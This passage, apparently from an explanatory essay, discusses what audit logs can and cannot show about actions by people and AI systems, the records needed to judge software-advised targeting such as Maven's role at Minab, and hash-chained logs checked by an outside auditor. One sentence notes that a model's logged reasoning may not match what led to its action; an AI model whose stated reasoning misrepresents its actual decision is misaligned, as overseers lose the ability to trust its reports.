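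A log is weaker evidence of why a person or model acted. A four-second gap between a request and the manager's approval suggests that the manager did not read the request, but the manager might have studied the invoice beforehand. The model's written reasoning, if logged, may not match what led to the action. The log also contains only what passed through the enforcement point, so a deletion made with a stray token may appear only in the hosting company's records.

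When software only advises, investigators need a record of what the person saw as well as a record of actions. For Minab, the records would need to show the recommendation, the date of the image behind it, any warning on the screen, and how long the reviewer spent on the recommendation. If the Pentagon has these records, they could settle most of the dispute over Maven's role. The US directive requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but Maven presumably falls outside it.

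The party that keeps the log often has a reason to change it. Software can give each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the sequence. This does not reveal omissions or entries that were false from the start, and whoever controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint. A firm can guard against recalculation by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor each day, which costs almost nothing and discloses none of the firm's data.
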